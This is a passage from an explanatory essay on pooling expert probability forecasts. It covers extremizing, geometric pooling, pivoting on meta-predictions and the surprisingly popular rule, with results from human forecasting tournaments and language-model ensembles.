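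Tang and Zhang imagine a hospital with more detailed records. It knows what probability each doctor gives each patient, but not who has the disease. Suppose there are three equally common types of patient. One doctor gives types 1 and 2 a probability of 30% and type 3 a probability of 70%. The other gives type 1 a probability of 10% and types 2 and 3 a probability of 60%. If both doctors are calibrated, the disease rate is 10% in type 1 and averages 30% across types 1 and 2, so it must be 50% in type 2. The hospital can therefore build a calibrated forecaster that gives the three types probabilities of 10%, 50% and 70%, and is more informative than either doctor.

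This method fails in the four-state example, where the calibrated reports determine only the averages over pairs of states. It can also be hard to compute. Tang and Zhang prove that finding the best combined forecaster is practical if it may randomise between answers. If it must always give the same answer for the same type of patient, the problem is intractable in general, even with two experts.

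A decision-maker can also ask each expert for more than one number. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) describes a group estimating a quantity that is the sum of several independent influences. Each expert sees one private influence and one that everyone sees, and reports the total of the two. With a hundred experts and influences of equal size, the best formula for combining the reports accounts for only about 4% of the variance in the quantity.

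A decision-maker can get past the ceiling on correlated experts by asking one of them to predict a colleague's report, which reveals the shared evidence. Suppose three experts report 5, 4 and 6, and the first predicts that the second will report 3. Private influences average zero, so the first expert's best guess about a colleague's report is the shared influence, 3. The private influences are therefore 2, 1 and 3, and the right answer is 3 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 9.

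Suppose any subset of the experts may share evidence that nobody else has. Frongillo and colleagues show that n questions are then enough to recover all the information held by n experts. With only d questions, the best possible guarantee is a loss of at most 1 − d/n of that information, so five questions to ten experts may lose half of it. The decision-maker doesn't need a model of the evidence, but Frongillo and colleagues assume that each expert knows the probabilities of all the possible evidence, including evidence her colleagues may have seen.

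## Extremizing, and how the pooling rules score on real forecasts

The methods in the last section need a model of the panel, a record of its past forecasts or extra questions to its members. Tournament organisers often have only the reports. Many of them average the reports and then move the result further from a chosen reference point, which researchers call extremizing. In log-odds, the rule is

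extremized log-odds = r + d × (average log-odds − r)

where r is the log-odds of the reference point and d is the factor. A factor of 1 returns the geometric pool, and a factor above 1 extremizes it. A factor between 0 and 1 moves it back toward the reference point.

### Where to measure from

The three drug forecasters' reports of 50% have average log-odds of 0. The public summary supports 33%, or log-odds of −0.69, so the average lies 0.69 above it. Tripling that distance gives −0.69 + 3 × 0.69 = 1.39, which is the correct 80%. If the reference point is 50% instead, the distance is zero, and multiplying it by any factor leaves the pooled forecast at 50%.

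For n people, extremizing by a factor of n away from the shared evidence is the same as multiplicative pooling. A different factor can make up for a wrong reference point, but only for particular sets of reports. For example, doubling the distance from the 20% prior also turns three reports of 50% into 80%. But if one private item is unfavourable, so that the reports are 50%, 50% and 22%, the evidence supports 53%. Tripling the distance from 33% still gives the correct 53%, while doubling the distance from 20% gives 63%.

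In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl and colleagues use the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast reflects strong signs of rain. If forecasters average 40%, doubling the distance from 50% in log-odds lowers the figure to 31%, while doubling the distance from 10% raises it to 80%. Lichtendahl and colleagues therefore extremize away from the base rate. They point out that the existing methods they compare either assume a reference point of 50% or leave out the base rate.

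### Two reasons to extremize

In 2014, Baron and colleagues gave two reasons for extremizing, which Peng and colleagues summarise as compression of the probability scale and partly independent information.

Compression happens because probabilities stop at 0% and 100%. Someone who should say 95% can be at most 5 points too high but as much as 95 points too low. Suppose the evidence supports 95%, half the forecasters overstate the log-odds by 1.5, and the other half understate them by 1.5. They report 98.8% and 80.9%, which average 89.9%. Multiplying the log-odds of that average by 1.35 brings it back to 95%. The geometric pool, which averages log-odds, is 95% without correction because the errors cancel. Compression is therefore a reason to extremize an average of probabilities, but not an average of log-odds.

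Partly independent information is a reason to extremize both. Baron and colleagues argue that if every forecaster says 60% and each has different information, someone who knew all of it "would have a right to much higher confidence."

### A factor that works without a model

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, look for an extremizing factor that performs reasonably well however the experts' information overlaps. They consider estimates of a quantity, such as next year's GDP growth. If growth has averaged 3% and three models predict 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%, the average prediction is 1.33%. Extremizing by a factor of 1.5 moves that average further from the historical 3%, to 0.5%.

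They score a rule by how much it reduces mean squared error compared with always giving the prior. They divide this by the reduction that someone with all the experts' information would achieve. The table gives the fraction each approach can guarantee.

| Experts | Trusting one at random | Plain average | Upper limit for any rule that ignores the prior | Average extremized away from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
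| 2 | 50% | 71% | 71% | 76% |
| 3 | 33% | 52% | 56% | 60% |
| 5 | 20% | 34% | 36% | 41% |
| 7 | 14% | 25% | 27% | 31% |

Hardly anything can improve on the plain average's guarantee without using the prior, but extremizing with the prior does better than any rule that doesn't use it. The extremizing factor used for the last column depends on the number of experts and approaches √3, or about 1.73, in large groups.

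These guarantees require a condition called projective substitutes, which means roughly that each extra expert's information adds less than it would have added to a smaller group. The condition excludes cases like the two coins, where each forecaster's information is useless without the other's.

Two cases show why a fixed factor has to be a compromise. Suppose the prior estimate is 0. If all k experts saw the same signal, their average is already correct. If each saw a separate signal and the quantity is the sum of the signals, the average should be multiplied by k. A factor of d loses (d − 1)² of the possible improvement when the signal is the same, and (1 − d/k)² when the signals are separate. The losses are equal at d = 2k/(k + 1), which is 1.5 for three experts and stays below 2 for any number of experts. This factor guarantees 4k/(k + 1)² of the possible improvement, and Neyman and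 Roughgarden prove that no fixed factor can guarantee more.

Forecasters have since applied the factor of 1.73 to log-odds, but the proof covers only estimates of quantities. Neyman himself has advised choosing the factor based on forecasting data.

### When to move toward the middle

Shared evidence can make the average too extreme. The model in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* gives an example. Two analysts estimate the chance that a new borrower will default, and both start by thinking every default rate is equally likely. Each has seen the records of two earlier borrowers. One saw two defaults and says 75%, and the other saw one and says 50%. Their average is 62.5%.

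If the analysts looked at four different borrowers, three of the four defaulted, which supports 67%. If they had one borrower in common, that borrower must have defaulted, because the first analyst saw only defaults. Together they then saw two defaults among three borrowers, which supports 60%. In that case the average should move toward the prior of 50%, because it counts the shared default twice.

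The same overlap would not justify such a move if both analysts had said 75%. Together they would know of three defaults among three borrowers, which supports a forecast of 80%.

When experts share no evidence, the average of their probabilities can also be too far from a low prior. Suppose the prior is 5% and two experts with independent evidence report 1% and 50%. The average is 25.5%, but multiplicative pooling gives 16%, because the average gives too little weight to the evidence behind the 1% report. The geometric pool is 9%, so it needs extremizing, while the arithmetic average needs to move toward the prior.

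Lichtendahl and colleagues tested their method on 1,056,724 mortgages, of which 8.5% ended in default, and 72,983 used cars, of which 12.3% were defective. For each dataset, they pooled the probabilities from three machine-learning models trained on the same records. Their pool was further from the base rate than the plain average about 80% of the time, and in the remaining cases moving the average away from the base rate would have been the wrong correction.

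The gains were small. The table gives log scores with the sign reversed, so lower is better.

| Pooling rule | Mortgages | Used cars |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.2337 | 0.2946 |
| Plain average | 0.2347 | 0.2966 |
| Average with fitted weights | 0.2330 | 0.2932 |
| Extremized geometric pool | 0.2329 | 0.2928 |
| Lichtendahl and colleagues' pool | 0.2327 | 0.2925 |

Fitting the weights produced most of the improvement over the plain average. Models that have learned from the same records probably have little private evidence, so extremizing their pooled forecast would add little.

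### How the right factor shrinks with overlap

In the last section's log-odds model, the right extremizing factor is the equivalent number of independent experts, so it falls as the correlation between the experts rises. The factor multiplies the difference between the average log-odds and the prior log-odds.

The partial information framework of Satopää and colleagues also gives a factor that shrinks with overlap. It multiplies the distance from 50% on the probit scale, which resembles log-odds but uses the normal curve. For the last section's three forecasters, who each use a fifth of the information that decides an event and all report 60%, the factors are:

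| Proportion of each forecaster's information that any other also has | Right factor | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.2 | 86% |
| 25% | 2.3 | 72% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 66% |
| 75% | 1.2 | 62% |
| 100% | 1 | 60% |

The factor also depends on how much the forecasters know. If each used two-fifths of the information instead of one-fifth, the factor at 50% overlap would rise from 1.6 to 1.8.

These are the best factors for someone who sees only the reports. Satopää and colleagues also compare the average with the forecast of someone who has all the evidence. They prove that when forecasters use different amounts of information, a small push away from 50% is more likely to bring the average closer to that forecast than to take it further away. But the ideal factor for an individual question can be any number, even a negative one.

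Extremizing by a large amount is riskier. Doubling the log-odds of an 80% forecast gives 94%. This change improves the expected Brier score only if events like this one happen more than 87% of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts. The score improves by about 0.04 if the event happens and gets worse by about 0.25 if it doesn't.

### Geopolitical questions

In 2014 Satopää, Baron and others pooled the forecasts of about 1,300 people in the Good Judgment Project on 69 geopolitical questions. An extremized geometric pool had the best Brier score, and the plain geometric pool beat the arithmetic average and the median. They fitted the extremizing factor to the data and found a range that includes Neyman and Roughgarden's later figure of 1.73.

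Satopää and colleagues ran a smaller test on the project's superforecasters, the top 1% of its forecasters each year. In the project's second year, 44 of them made forecasts about 123 events, with an average of 24 forecasts per event. One question was whether France would withdraw at least 500 troops from Mali by a given date.

| Pooling rule | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic average | 0.132 |
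| Geometric pool | 0.128 |
| Partial information pool | 0.123 |
| Always forecasting the overall frequency | 0.152 |

The partial information pool uses the reports on each event to work out how far to extremize, so it needed no past outcomes. But only 23 of the 123 events happened, and the pool extremized away from 50%. Most forecasts were presumably below 50%, so pushing them toward zero would have helped even if the forecasters had no private evidence to recover. With so few events, the gap of 0.005 could also be luck.

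### Metaculus questions

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast public events and can revise their forecasts until a question closes. A 2021 comparison covered 899 of its resolved yes-or-no questions, 36% of which resolved yes. The comparison scored each pooling rule twice, once with equal weights and once with more weight on recent forecasts.

| Pooling rule | Brier score, equal weights | Brier score, recent forecasts weighted more |
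|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic average | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric pool | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Extremized from 50%, fitted factor (1.50 or 1.55) | 0.126 | 0.111 |
| Extremized from 50%, Neyman and Roughgarden's factor | 0.126 | 0.111 |
| Extremized from 36%, Neyman and Roughgarden's factor | 0.120 | 0.106 |

The two factors did equally well, although one came from these questions and the other from a theorem about a different kind of estimate. Changing the reference point from 50% to 36% helped about as much as extremizing from 50% had, but nobody could have known the 36% in advance, because it came from the same questions used to score the methods.

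Extremizing did not help in every comparison. On about 850 Metaculus questions, with a median of 78 forecasters per question, extremizing by a factor of 2.5 barely changed the Brier score. It improved from 0.117 to 0.116 when recent forecasts were weighted more, and worsened from 0.130 to 0.131 with equal weights. The log score worsened under both weightings, from 0.371 to 0.387 with recency weights and from 0.410 to 0.431 with equal weights. A factor of 2.5 turns 90% into 99.6%, and the log score penalises a miss at 99.6% more than twice as heavily as a miss at 90%.

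The community's pooled forecasts were also more underconfident before 2020 than afterwards, so an extremizing factor that suited the older questions was too large for the newer ones. On 330 more recent questions, the geometric pool scored 0.090, the median 0.091 and the arithmetic average 0.094.

On Metaculus, taking the geometric mean of the "yes" probabilities without rescaling scored 0.128 with equal weights, slightly better than the geometric pool. This rule always gives a lower figure than the geometric pool unless everyone agrees, which helped because Metaculus forecasters had tended to overestimate the chance of "yes". The advantage had nothing to do with private evidence, and it disappeared in a later run of the comparison.

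Giving recent forecasts more weight improved every rule's score by 0.013 to 0.016, a bigger gain than came from switching from the arithmetic average to the geometric pool. An old forecast leaves out public evidence that has appeared since, so it differs from a new one in a way that extremizing cannot correct.

Hassoun, Powell and MacKay refine this weighting in *Kairosis*. For each moment in a question's history, they estimate the probability that the forecasts before and after it come from different distributions. Forecasts made since the most recent probable change get the most weight. On a 2017 question about whether Donald Trump would still be president in 2019, their method found a probable change in early August, so it gave later forecasts weights of 0.8 to 1 and earlier ones less than 0.25. Across 650 Metaculus questions, a median with these weights outperformed standard methods.

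### Groups of language models

Tests on language models have found smaller differences between rules. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark of questions from prediction markets, forecasting sites and datasets, compared ways to pool forecasts from three models. The median and a trimmed mean both scored 0.197, and two versions of the geometric mean scored 0.194. Each score had a margin of error of about 0.024, eight times the 0.003 gap between the two results.

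*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) pooled forecasts from twelve models using only the median, so it could not compare pooling rules. The models scored 0.20 and a human crowd scored 0.19, a difference that was not statistically significant.

In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), averaging repeated forecasts improved accuracy on 1,610 questions, with diminishing returns after the first few forecasts. Small variations on the plain average made no meaningful difference. Repeated forecasts from one system differ mainly because its output is partly random, so they contain much more noise than private evidence. Averaging suits such forecasts, as it suited the guesses of the ox's weight.

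Combining different models can also help very little. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) compared seven models on 104 football matches and found that their forecasts largely overlapped. The individual models' Brier scores ranged from 0.506 to 0.546, and an equal-weight average improved on the typical model's score by only 0.0047. For an average of probabilities, this gain equals the mean squared distance between the models' forecasts and the average, as an earlier section showed. The small gain therefore means that the models hardly disagreed, but it can't show whether they were all missing the same evidence.

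Peng and colleagues fitted the amount of extremizing to data. In one of their rules, each model's log-odds get a fitted weight, and the weights need not sum to 1. If they sum to 1.5, the result is a weighted geometric pool extremized from 50% by a factor of 1.5. They also fitted weights on the probabilities themselves, and this linear version produced the successful pairs of weaker models described in the last section. In all 16 groups, a pair of weaker models pooled this way had a Brier score within 5% of the best model's.

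Peng and colleagues recalibrated models individually to test whether fitted weights helped only by correcting each model's overconfidence or underconfidence. Recalibration alone could not generally explain the gains, so the paired models must have complemented each other to some extent. The linear rule's success also shows that a geometric pool is not always the best starting point once there are enough past questions to fit the weights.

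### Why most questions cannot separate the rules

The arithmetic average and the geometric pool usually give almost the same answer. For reports of 30% and 60%, they give 45% and 44.5%. In simulated groups of ten whose individual forecasts mostly fell between 10% and 90%, the two pools typically differed by at most 3 percentage points. The gap could reach 18 points when individual forecasts ranged from about 1% to 99%. In 1978, Seaver compared the rules using 11 groups of four people who answered 100 general-knowledge questions. The two rules performed about equally well, but individual forecasts stayed between 5% and 95%.

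A small gap takes many questions to detect, because luck affects each question's score much more than the choice of rule does. Suppose two rules' forecasts differ by g on every question, and the better rule always gives the true probability t. The better rule's Brier score is lower by g² on average. The difference between the two scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 2g√(t(1 − t)). For the average lead to be two standard errors, a test needs about

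16t(1 − t)/g²

independent questions. If two people report 10% and 50%, the arithmetic average is 30% and the geometric pool is 25%. If 25% is correct, a test would need 1,200 questions like this one to separate the rules. A gap of 3 points near 50% would take about 4,400. In the drug example, where the choice is between 50% and 80%, fewer than 30 would be enough.

Tests can therefore detect a badly wrong amount of extremizing much more easily than they can distinguish between two kinds of average. They need more questions than the formula gives, because many questions in a tournament depend on the same events.

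### What fitted factors say about shared evidence

If forecasters are calibrated and the reference point is right, the best extremizing factor equals the equivalent number of independent forecasters. The fitted factor of 1.5 for Metaculus would then mean that 78 forecasters had about as much evidence as 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.66. That correlation seems plausible for people who read the same news.

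But the factor also depends on how well calibrated the forecasters are. If each forecaster doubled the log-odds that her evidence justified, a crowd that needed a factor of 3 would appear to need only 1.5. The correlation would then be about 0.32, and the 78 forecasters would be worth three independent ones. Underconfident forecasters would make the fitted factor too large. Pooled scores alone can't separate the effect of correlation from that of miscalibration, but each forecaster's own record can show whether she is overconfident.

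The Good Judgment Project's data suggest that overlap explains at least some of the variation in fitted factors. Extremizing generally improved the average forecast of ordinary participants, but superforecaster teams needed little or none. Satopää and colleagues attribute this to how much these teams know and share. Each member's forecast already uses most of what the team has found, so the average leaves out little.

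Participants who rated their own expertise more highly also needed less extremizing. In Satopää and colleagues' model, better-informed forecasters need more extremizing if the proportion of information they share stays the same. The model can therefore explain the experts' lower extremizing factor only if they also shared a larger proportion of their information.

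## Asking forecasters what others will say

In the earlier bent-coin example, ten people each saw 10 shared tosses and 10 private ones, and all of them reported 65%. The shared tosses could have had 8 heads and each private run 5, which supports 52.7%, or the shared tosses could have had 5 heads and each private run 8, which supports 77.3%.

A second question can tell these cases apart: what will the others say, on average? A forecaster's answer is called a meta-prediction.

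### Solving for the two fractions

In the first case, a group member estimates the coin's bias at 65%, so she expects another member's 10 private tosses to have about 6.5 heads. Adding the 8 shared heads makes 14.5 in 20, so she expects the others' estimates to average 72.5%. In the second case, her own estimate is the same, but she expects the others' to average 57.5%.

Someone who knows that each person saw 10 shared and 10 private tosses can work backwards from the two answers to s, the fraction of heads in the shared tosses, and t, the fraction in the private ones.

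1. Each report gives the two samples equal weight, so (s + t)/2 = 65%.
2. Each meta-prediction replaces the other person's unknown private result with the forecaster's own estimate, so (s + 65%)/2 = 72.5%.
3. The second equation gives s = 80%, and the first then gives t = 50%.
4. Combining all 110 tosses at these rates gives 52.7%.

The same steps give s = 50% and t = 80% in the second case. If people's private results differ, the calculation uses the average report and the average meta-prediction.

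### How far to move the average

Outside a laboratory, nobody knows the sample sizes. Palley and Soll's method in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019), called pivoting, moves the average report away from the average meta-prediction. Its simplest version, the minimal pivot, moves it by the gap between the two:

minimal pivot = 2 × average report − average meta-prediction

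For the coin this is 130% − 72.5% = 57.5%. The error falls from 12.3 percentage points to 4.8.

Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, explains why the minimal pivot usually stops short. In Palley and Soll's model, a proportion p of the group has private evidence and gives it weight w in their estimates. In a large group, the private evidence averages out to the truth. The average report therefore lies a fraction pw of the way from the shared evidence to the truth, and the average meta-prediction lies only (pw)² of the way. For the coin, pw is 1/2. If the shared evidence supports 80% and the truth is 50%, the average report is halfway, at 65%, and the average meta-prediction is a quarter of the way, at 72.5%.

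The remaining distance from the average report to the truth is the gap between the two averages divided by pw. Since pw can't exceed 1, the right correction is at least as large as the gap, and the minimal pivot makes the smallest correction that the model allows. Rilling's neutral pivot doubles it:

neutral pivot = 3 × average report − 2 × average meta-prediction

If the truth is at least one gap away, moving the estimate by two gaps can't leave it further from the truth than it started. Rilling proves that two is the largest multiple for which this holds for every possible p and w. He calculates that the neutral pivot beats the minimal pivot 94% of the time if p and w are each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, though real groups may not follow that pattern.

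The guarantee holds only for large groups. In the coin example the neutral pivot is always 50%, while the right answer depends on how many people made private tosses:

| People in the group | Full record | Error of the average (65%) | Error of the minimal pivot (57.5%) | Error of the neutral pivot (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 5 points | 2.5 points | 10 points |
| 5 | 55% | 10 points | 2.5 points | 5 points |
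| 10 | 52.7% | 12.3 points | 4.8 points | 2.7 points |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 15 points | 7.5 points | 0 points |

When Rilling drew groups of different sizes from real data, the neutral pivot did badly in groups of about five. He attributes this to sampling error, because averages of only a few reports are unreliable. The table shows a second reason. A small group has little private evidence, so it should give the shared evidence more weight.

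### Coins, groceries and trivia

Palley's (2016) dissertation, *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared*, introduced pivoting and describes three experiments, one controlled and two in real-world contexts. The controlled experiment used 72 biased coins and varied who saw which tosses. In one arrangement everyone had private tosses, and in another only some people did. In a third, the better-informed people had all seen the same extra tosses, so nobody's evidence was strictly private.

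Rilling compared several methods on these coin data, on Palley and Soll's data about the prices of pictured groceries, and on other researchers' data. Two of the methods need explaining:

- Knowledge weighting, by Palley and Satopää, takes a weighted average of the reports. It uses the meta-predictions to choose weights that would recover all the group's evidence if everyone reported perfectly.
- Peker's surprising overshoot counts how many people guessed too high about the group's average. If 70% did, it takes the report at the 30th percentile. Its answer is always somebody's actual report, so it would leave ten identical reports of 65% unchanged.

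The table shows how much each method reduced the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) of the plain average.

| Task | Minimal pivot | Knowledge weighting | Surprising overshoot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, everyone has private tosses | 29% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Coins, some people have private tosses | 16% | 21% | 22% | 27% |
| Coins, some people share extra tosses | 8% | 7% | 13% | 8% |
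| Grocery prices | 7% | 8% | 7% | 13% |
| Calories in pictured food | 5% | 6% | 4% | 9% |
| Basketball, round of 64 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Trivia, easiest level | 14% | 18% | 26% | 25% |
| Trivia, hardest level | 4% | 6% | 4% | 8% |

The neutral pivot had the lowest error on eight of Rilling's twelve datasets and beat the plain average on all of them, though the difference on two was not significant at the 10% level. The gains were largest when the experimenters had arranged the evidence to match the model, smaller for everyday estimates, and almost zero for basketball.

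Rilling also used the correct answers to work out which multiple of the gap would have been best. It was above 1 on every dataset, above 2 on nine and as high as 7.8 for groceries. In the model, a multiple of 7.8 means that private evidence had only about 13% of the weight in the average report. But people may also have shrunk the gap by expecting others to think much as they did, in which case the multiple would partly correct for that mistake.

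### Mistakes about other people

Errors in meta-predictions can make the correction too small or too large. If the coin-watchers assumed that everyone else would agree with them, they would give 65% as both their forecast and their meta-prediction, and pivoting would change nothing. If they remembered the shared tosses but forgot that the others had private ones, their meta-prediction would be 80%. The minimal pivot would then be 50%, close to the correct 52.7%, but the neutral pivot would be 35%, farther from it than the plain average.

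The online companion to *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* compares people's answers in the coin experiment with those of an ideal reasoner. People's reports and meta-predictions were both closer to 50% than the ideal reasoner's. Palley and Soll suspect that participants already believed that coins are usually fair, although the experiment had not given them that prior. As a result, the minimal pivot helped most when a coin's true bias was near 50% and least when it was near 0% or 100%, where extremizing is supposed to help most.

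### Asking directly what everyone knows

An earlier method asks people directly about the shared evidence. In *Eliminating Public Knowledge Biases in Small Group Predictions*, Chen, Fine and Huberman (2002) had each participant give two sets of probabilities, one for what she believed and one for what she thought everybody knew, and divided the first by the second to isolate her private evidence.

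In the drug example, a forecaster would report odds of 1:1 for her own belief and 1:2 for the odds based on what everyone knows, so her private evidence has a likelihood ratio of 2. Multiplying the three forecasters' ratios gives 8. When everyone has the same public evidence, one version of the method multiplies this by the public odds once, which gives 4:1, or 80%. This is multiplicative pooling in which the participants supply the divisor. The general version, for groups whose members may have different public evidence, leaves out the public odds and would give 8:1, or 89%.

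Chen, Fine and Huberman tested the general version in five sessions at Hewlett-Packard Laboratories, with nine to eleven Stanford students in each. The students had to identify which of ten states was true from balls drawn from an urn, which held three balls for the true state and one for each of the others. Some of the draws were public. To find out what evidence was public, the experimenters asked the students what everyone knew and matched each student with the one whose answer was most similar. They paid more for a closer match, and more if the partner had put a high probability on the true state. The students also traded in a small market, which the experimenters used to adjust for attitudes to risk.

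The next table shows how far each forecast is from the forecast of someone who had seen every draw. A score of 0% is a perfect match, and 100% is the score of someone who has seen no draws and thinks all ten states are equally likely.

| Draws seen by each student | Market price | Best student | Reports multiplied, no correction | Corrected with students' answers | Corrected with the true public evidence |
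|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 private, 2 public | 64% | 70% | 157% | 62% | 21% |
| 2 private, 2 public (repeat) | 69% | 65% | 205% | 56% | 18% |
| 3 private, 1 public | 81% | 62% | 152% | 43% | 22% |
| 3 private, 1 public for half the group | 53% | 67% | 60% | 50% | 44% |
| 3 private, 1 of 2 different public draws | 52% | 77% | 58% | 66% | 31% |

In three sessions, one or two public draws were enough to make the multiplied reports, without a correction, worse than a forecast made with no information. The same formula had scored between 14% and 28% in earlier sessions with only private draws. Correcting the forecast with the students' own answers about the public evidence recovered much of the lost accuracy. But in the last session, where different people had seen different public draws, the corrected forecast was worse than both the market and the uncorrected forecast.

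The last column shows how much the students' answers left out. In most sessions, the same formula was far more accurate when the experimenters supplied the true public evidence. Chen, Fine and Huberman assume that people can tell their public evidence from their private evidence, but these students often couldn't do it well, even though their screens labelled each draw.

### Pivoting a yes-or-no forecast

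Palley and Soll's model is about estimates of quantities, such as a coin's bias, and not about yes-or-no events such as a drug's approval, but pivoting can still help with these. A drug forecaster who reports 50% should expect a colleague to report 50% with probability 45% and 22% otherwise, an average of 35%. One who reports 22% should expect an average of 32%. Among drugs with an encouraging summary, the pivots would be:

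| Favourable private items | Average report | Average meta-prediction | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 32% | 12% | 2% | 9% |
| One | 31% | 33% | 30% | 28% | 25% |
| Two | 41% | 34% | 48% | 54% | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 35% | 65% | 81% | 80% |

The plain average has a Brier score of 0.192, the minimal pivot 0.178 and the neutral pivot 0.175. The best possible score is 0.173. The neutral pivot comes this close partly by luck. With a thousand forecasters and a drug that is going to be approved, the average report would be 39% and the average meta-prediction 34%. The neutral pivot would then be 49%, even though the combined evidence would make approval almost certain.

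The direction of the gap is still informative. In a large group, the average report is higher than the average meta-prediction if the drug will be approved and lower if it will fail. If the drug were going to fail, for example, the average report would be 31% and the average meta-prediction 33%.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, turned this comparison into a voting rule. It has three steps:

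1. Each person votes for an answer.
2. Each person predicts what percentage of the others will choose each answer.
3. The rule selects the answer that got more votes than people predicted, even if most people voted against it.

The question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania illustrates the rule. Most people say yes because they know that Philadelphia is a large, historic city in Pennsylvania. The minority who say no probably also know that the capital is Harrisburg. The yes voters expect nearly everyone to agree with them, and the no voters expect to be outnumbered, so both groups predict a large yes vote. The rule selects "no" because the actual yes vote is smaller than predicted.

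Weighting the votes by confidence would not be enough. Prelec and colleagues prove this with two simplified questions, one modelled on the Philadelphia question and the other on whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. In the model, voters know how common yes votes would be under each answer, and they reason perfectly from their own vote.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
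| Correct answer | No | Yes |
| Share who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes predicted by yes voters | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes predicted by no voters | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

Any rule that used only the votes and confidences would give the same answer to both questions, and so would get one wrong. The predictions differ because the background evidence that voters share is different for the two cities.

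The rule works in this model because nobody is certain of the answer, so everyone predicts a yes vote somewhere between the share expected if the answer is yes and the share expected if it is no. In a large group, the actual yes vote comes close to the share expected under the true answer, so the correct answer gets a larger share of the vote than forecasters predicted on average.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 yes-or-no items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items where people also gave their confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence.

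The art study shows how the surprisingly popular rule removes shared evidence. Professionals know that expensive works are rare, so they hesitate to price any unfamiliar work above $30,000. Each vote includes that same base rate, so a majority vote in effect counts it once per voter. An average professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. The rule lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

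The rule cut errors by only 14% on general-knowledge questions, compared with 48% on state capitals. For 81% of the general-knowledge questions, people predicted a vote split between 40% and 60%, which left the rule little to correct. People who have no idea what others think often guess an even split, and Prelec and colleagues note that such guesses bring the result closer to a majority vote.

Unlike pivoting, which corrects an estimate, the rule selects an answer, so a governor can't use it to learn whether the chance of a hurricane is 55% or 95%. For forecasts, Prelec and colleagues suggest asking whether an event is more likely than not, given current evidence. The rule can then find the answer that the group's evidence supports, though that answer may turn out to be wrong.

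### Language models

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, applied the surprisingly popular idea to groups of language models that answer multiple-choice questions. They used the models' answers to many questions to calculate how often one model gives an answer when another does, instead of asking the models for predictions. This calculation doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They proved that, on average, the correct answer leads by at least as much under majority voting as under the surprisingly popular rule.

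Ai and colleagues attribute this to language models having weaker systematic biases than human crowds, which leaves the rule less to correct. Their main model also leaves little room for such biases. It assumes that every language model does at least as well as chance and that the models' errors are independent given the correct answer. Under those conditions, the majority answer of a large group is almost always right. They extend their results to dependent errors. Their own rule, which uses the same correlations differently, did beat majority voting on standard benchmarks and a maternal-health dataset.

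But real models can share a bias. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. All three gave the weakest work too many marks and the strongest too few. None of four ways of combining their marks reliably improved accuracy, including an exploratory variant of the surprisingly popular method. That variant chose the mark with the most probability in the models' averaged predictions and did not compare predicted with actual popularity, so it did not directly test the original rule. The original would also struggle with this kind of error, because if all the models compress the scale and expect one another to do so, no mark will be more popular than they predicted.

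### Questions that nobody can check soon

Pivoting and the surprisingly popular rule need no past record and no outcome, so they are attractive for long-range forecasts. But the human experiments described here used coins, prices, trivia and other questions that had known answers or soon would. People may find it harder to guess what others think about an event decades away, especially if they have never discussed it.

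Forecasters also need a reason to answer carefully. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 ways of rewarding honest answers that nobody can verify, and gives long-term forecasts and the risk of a global catastrophe as uses for them. A reward that arrives only after a catastrophic pandemic gives an expert little reason to answer carefully, so many of the schemes pay people according to what others say.

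Paying people only to match one another encourages them to leave out private evidence. In an example from Lehmann, someone who recognises an animal as an Iberian lynx does better by labelling it "lynx", because others probably won't know the species. A drug forecaster paid to match an honest colleague would report 35% instead of 50%. If her colleague did the same, neither report would reflect their private evidence.

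Reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, reduces this problem by rewarding a group for how close its median comes to another group's median, which should contain more evidence than one person's guess. They tested a version with 1,284 people on ten forecasting tasks. Participants who expected to earn more by predicting what superforecasters would say gave more accurate forecasts than those with no incentive. Even so, Lehmann judges the evidence for such schemes "sparse and weak" and doesn't yet recommend them for science, policy or business, mainly because respondents find most of them hard to understand.

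Forecasters can also answer strategically. A member of a ten-person panel who wanted a higher pooled figure could lower her meta-prediction by 30 points, raising the minimal pivot by 3 points and the neutral pivot by 6. Prelec and colleagues recommend paying for accurate predictions to discourage this, but on a long-range question the only predictions that can be scored at the time are those about what the others said.

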